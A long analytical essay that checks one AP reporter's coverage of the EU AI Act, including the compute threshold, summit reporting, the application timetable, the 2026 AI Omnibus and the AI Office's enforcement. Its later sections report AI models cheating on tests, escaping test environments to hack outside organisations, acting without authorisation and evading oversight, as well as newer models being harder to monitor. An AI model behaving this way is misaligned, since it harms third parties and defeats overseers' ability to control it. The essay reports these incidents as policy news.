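For a story written around midnight without a final text, this is a good summary, and most of it matches the law. The European Commission's question-and-answer page adds some details that Chan left out both then and in his March 2024 explainer. Developers of models with systemic risk must run state-of-the-art evaluations that test for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Open-source models can qualify for an exemption from some of the documentation. Every provider without that exemption must give certain information to the companies that build on its model. This last duty addresses McGowan's "food chain" argument, so a reader who remembered it from Monday would not have learned on Friday how the law dealt with it.

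Parliament had wanted thorough documentation of copyrighted works, but the final law requires only a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Chan correctly reported this in March 2024 as a "detailed summary", but he didn't point out the difference from AP's June 2023 story. The difference matters because writers and musicians may well be unable to tell from a summary whether a company has used their work.

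Chan was wrong about which models the energy-reporting rule covers. In December he listed it among the extra duties for the most advanced models, and in March he wrote that the companies behind those models must "disclose how much energy their models use". According to the Commission's page, providers of general-purpose models must disclose energy consumption whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. The additional energy requirement for the top tier is an assessment of efficiency. The error is easy to excuse in December but harder to excuse in March, when Parliament was voting on a finished text.

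### The compute threshold

None of these stories explains how a model qualifies as a systemic risk. As its main test, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A chip doing a thousand trillion of them a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days.

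A provider whose model is above the threshold may contest the presumption by asking the Commission to accept that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria in an annex, and may update the threshold as technology changes. This partly satisfies both sides in the talks, where Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself and the Council wanted the Commission to define them later.

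The AI Act regulates AI by its use, but these models have no fixed use, so for the most powerful ones the law considers how much computation was used to train them. Industry groups had attacked the idea in advance. A joint letter published by DigitalEurope (2023), a technology trade association, objected that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact", and Bitkom called the tiered approach a mistake because a model's size doesn't indicate its risk. Bitkom has a point, since a smaller model can be dangerous and a huge one harmless. Still, a developer can calculate training compute before anyone uses the model, but not the harm the model will do, and the Commission can make exceptions in some cases where compute is a poor guide to risk.

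In March 2024 Chan gave examples instead, writing that the models with systemic risks "include" GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Familiar names help a general reader more than a computing threshold does, but they also make the category look like a list of products the EU picked, when it covers any large enough model from any company.

### "Existential dangers"

Chan wrote in the first sentence of the deal story that AI has "spurred warnings of existential dangers to humanity". Further down, he attributed the specific fears to unnamed "researchers", who worried that powerful models could boost disinformation, cyberattacks or the creation of bioweapons. He next reported rights groups' concern that secrecy about training data creates risks to daily life because so many services rely on the same few models. He also mentioned jobs, privacy and copyright.

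That is clearer than his story of 4 December, which attributed warnings of both existential and everyday danger to "researchers and rights groups" together. McGowan, the rights campaigner he quoted there, talked about accountability and did not mention human extinction. Neither story quotes a scientist who holds the extreme view or explains how AI might end humanity. The dangers they list are all things people might do with AI. Chan's December stories leave out the possibility that models could "escape human control", which the Commission's page on the Act also names as a systemic risk and which is central to many of the existential warnings.

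He had covered the subject a month earlier at the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park. *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks* (Chan and Lawless, 2023) covers the first day. Chan was probably the one at the summit, because a copy at Quartz, *Countries at a UK summit pledge to tackle AI's potentially 'catastrophic' risks* (Associated Press, 2023), has a Bletchley Park dateline and a note that Jill Lawless worked from London.

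Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They pledged to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about AI risks and to meet again, first at a virtual summit hosted by South Korea and then in France. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called this "a landmark achievement". Chan and Lawless agreed that getting the signatures was an achievement, but added in their own voice that the declaration was "light on details" and proposed no way to regulate AI. Their verdict is fair, and most readers would not have reached it from the UK government's press release (2023), which announced a "world-first agreement".

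The main challenge came from Kamala Harris, then US vice president, whose country had signed. She wanted governments to move faster and to address "the full spectrum" of risks. Her examples were an elderly man who lost his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm and a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake photos. She said such harms "to many people also feel existential", and also listed bias, discrimination and misinformation. Of Chan's stories on extreme risk in this period, this one does the most to compare it with everyday harms, because a senior politician had made that comparison and he could report it as news.

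The delegates also disagreed about open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for sharing the technology on open-source terms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that once such a system is released, "anybody can use it and tune it for malicious purposes". Chan and Lawless also wrote that open-source AI lets outside researchers find and fix problems quickly.

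AP's report on the second day of the UK summit was more dramatic. In the copy at Newsday (2023), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, compares the threat from AI to Nazism, and Musk doubts that humans can control something "far more intelligent than us". The report also covers an agreement between governments and companies to test models before release. Quartz, which ran the story as *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, credits it to Kinnard (2023), so it doesn't belong among Chan's.

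Nearly three years later, Chan reported a warning from King Charles III. On 17 September 2026 the king hosted AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, where he spoke of the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands" and asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". *The king and AI* (2026), which ABC News carried under Chan's byline, also notes that Britain plays a smaller part in a debate centred on American companies and their Chinese rivals.

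In 2023 the warnings Chan reported came mostly from outside the AI companies or were not attributed to anyone. Now he could cite Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a grave warning, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had written that the industry might need to slow down. He also reported that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight. The main theme of this story is loss of control, which was absent from the December 2023 stories, although the king's phrase about "the wrong hands" refers to misuse.

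Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had criticised the calls for a slowdown. At the meeting he said that each company should hold back a product until it is safe enough, as "we've always done". Nobody in the story mentions faulty algorithms, discrimination or deepfakes, the harms that Harris had stressed in 2023.

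## When the rules apply and who enforces them

On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament passed the final text of the AI Act by a large majority. Chan's explainer on the vote included a timetable for the next two years. Most of the timetable was right, but one part was wrong when he wrote it, and another is out of date because the EU has since changed the law.

### Adoption, entry into force and application

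An EU law enters into force on a date set in its text, after Parliament and the Council have adopted it. For the AI Act, that date was 1 August 2024, the twentieth day after publication in the EU's Official Journal. The Act became part of EU law that day, but nobody has to obey a particular rule until that rule's date of application, which can be years later. A company could still sell a social scoring system on 2 August 2024 without breaching the Act, because the bans did not apply until February 2025.

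Chan expected the Act to "officially become law by May or June", after formalities such as the member countries' approval. The Council approved it in May, but it didn't enter into force until August. He also wrote that the complete rules would be "in force" by mid-2026, by which he meant that they would apply by then. Most readers won't mind the difference, but anyone who looks up when the Act came into force will find a date two years earlier.

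His statement that the vote came "five years after regulations were first proposed" is more misleading, because it could suggest that lawmakers had worked on the text for five years. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, just under three years before the vote. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, had only promised a law on AI. Chan's wording is better later in the same story, where he writes that Brussels "first suggested" AI regulations in 2019.

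### The timetable in the story and in the law

Article 113 sets the dates when the law enters into force and applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* has the original version, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the current one.

| Rules | Chan, March 2024 | Law as adopted in 2024 | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | six months after the Act becomes law | 2 February 2025 | unchanged, but the new "nudification" ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
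| General-purpose models | a year after | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | by mid-2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | by mid-2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Chan correctly reported when the bans would start, but he wrote that countries would be "required to ban" the systems. The Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies and people directly, so the bans applied without national laws.

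He was also right about general-purpose models, but the Commission could not fine their providers for the first year because Article 113 delayed Article 101, which gives it that power. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules only from August 2027 for models that were already on the market. That date applies to GPT-4 and the Gemini models of the time, Chan's two examples of AI that would face extra scrutiny.

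Chan's mistake was to write that "the complete set of regulations, including requirements for high-risk systems" would be in force by mid-2026. This was correct for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and policing. But the 2024 law gave another year to AI that is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside check. Chan's examples of high-risk AI included critical infrastructure, which is in Annex III and was due in August 2026, and medical devices, which come under EU product law and had until August 2027. The sentence would have been accurate if he had written "most of the rules" instead of "the complete set".

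### The code of practice

The EU released its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the rules for these models began to apply. Newsday printed the Associated Press story without a byline, but the Courthouse News copy, *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply*, has Chan's name at the end.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the voluntary code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups. Providers that sign can show they meet the Act's duties by following the code, while those that don't sign must prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less certainty. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few that make the most advanced ones.

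Chan listed the code's three subjects correctly but was less accurate about whom it is for. He wrote that it would help "thousands of businesses" that use the technology comply, but it is for the much smaller group of companies that provide models. An insurer that only uses ChatGPT, for example, would not sign it. He also repeated the 7% maximum fine, which does not apply to breaches of a model provider's duties.

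The story gives more space to objections than to the code's contents. Meta called the regulations unworkable, though Chan didn't say which parts. US Vice President JD Vance had warned in February that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Mistral, had asked the EU in an open letter to postpone the rules for two years so that EU regulations, which they called "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex", could be simplified.

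Chan wrote that "there was no sign that Brussels was prepared to stop the clock." Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, reported for Reuters that the Commission wanted to cut red tape, head off criticism from Big Tech and make Europe more competitive.

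Chan's "no sign" sentence described the Commission's position in July 2025 and made no forecast. Unlike the "complete set" of March 2024, it was not a factual error that the law's text could have exposed. The rules his story was mainly about started on time, on 2 August 2025.

### The AI Omnibus

Chan's known stories on the Act's timetable stop before the delay, so this account of later events relies on other reporters and official texts. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Omnibus on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. To meet that deadline, lawmakers had the law enter into force three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

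The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons for the delay: many countries were late in setting up their authorities, and the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be suitable, for instance, but doesn't specify how an engineer should test that. Technical standards explain how, and a company that follows an official one can presume that it complies. Without them, each company would have had to work out its own method and hope that the regulator agreed.

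The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for products. The companies that wrote the open letter therefore got between half and two-thirds of the delay they had asked for on these systems, and no delay on general-purpose models.

For some systems, the delay will last longer than the new dates suggest. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring program that private employers first buy in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting those requirements, which gives developers a reason to launch early.

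In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus for doing too little. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. She is right that a later date doesn't make a duty lighter, but the Omnibus also made some modest changes that are more than cosmetic. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature meant only for convenience or efficiency is less likely to count as one. It also moved most of the requirements for AI in machinery to the EU's machinery law and softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

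### National authorities and the AI Office

In March 2024 Chan wrote that each EU country would set up its own AI watchdog, where citizens could file complaints, and that an AI Office in Brussels would supervise general-purpose models. The basic arrangement remains, but the AI Office now supervises much more than models.

Under the Omnibus, the Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group makes both. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the Office supervises ChatGPT. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, national authorities supervise both the firm and any employer that uses the tool. National authorities also continue to supervise some systems in sectors that already have their own supervisors.

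The Commission is also responsible for AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, such as Grok on X. For these systems, it starts from the risk assessments the platform must already produce under the Digital Services Act.

A citizen can still complain to a national watchdog, as Chan described, but the watchdog may have to pass a complaint about ChatGPT to the AI Office in Brussels. If the watchdog asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to agree or explain why it won't.

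### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) lists the power to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (Fortune, 2026). The US broadcaster WSOC-TV carried the same text as Fortune, so the article is probably an agency story, but there is no evidence that Chan wrote it.

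The duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes took effect the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can detect, but generators already on the market have until 2 December to add them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on these transparency duties by the end of July. This code is separate from the 2025 code that Chan covered.

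Xinhua also reported that enforcement of the bans would begin on 2 August 2026, which is partly true. The Act's chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, but its chapter on market surveillance, which covers how authorities find and investigate breaches, did not apply until the Act's general application date a year later.

Reports of the Office's size vary because they count different things. Stan's figure of 36 people is for the unit that evaluates models. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Fortune reported that another 38 people were joining to monitor AI companies. The Omnibus's preamble calls on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent experts, which suggests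 that lawmakers did not assume it would.

The Office had urgent work from the start. In July, two OpenAI models trying to cheat on a test broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and in September Google reported a similar incident with Gemini.

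The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen did not name the companies. In October she disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found the documents they volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which credits Euronews.

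By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from civil society groups, members of Parliament and researchers, including computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories urged EU leaders to use all the Act's powers if needed, up to fines and taking models off the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

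*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that critics had already attacked the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. Around the same time, Virkkunen told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, but she was discussing efforts to reach an international agreement despite US resistance, not answering those critics. In AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insists that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or bans. The complaint about speed is hard to judge after four months, given that the Commission's Grok investigation has run since January without a decision. The worry about verification is more serious because the Office's safety unit is small and the companies themselves disclosed the incidents the Office is asking about.

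Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

The Act also may not cover what happened. It exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers work done before a release, so the answer may depend on the model. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find the exemption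 harder to use.
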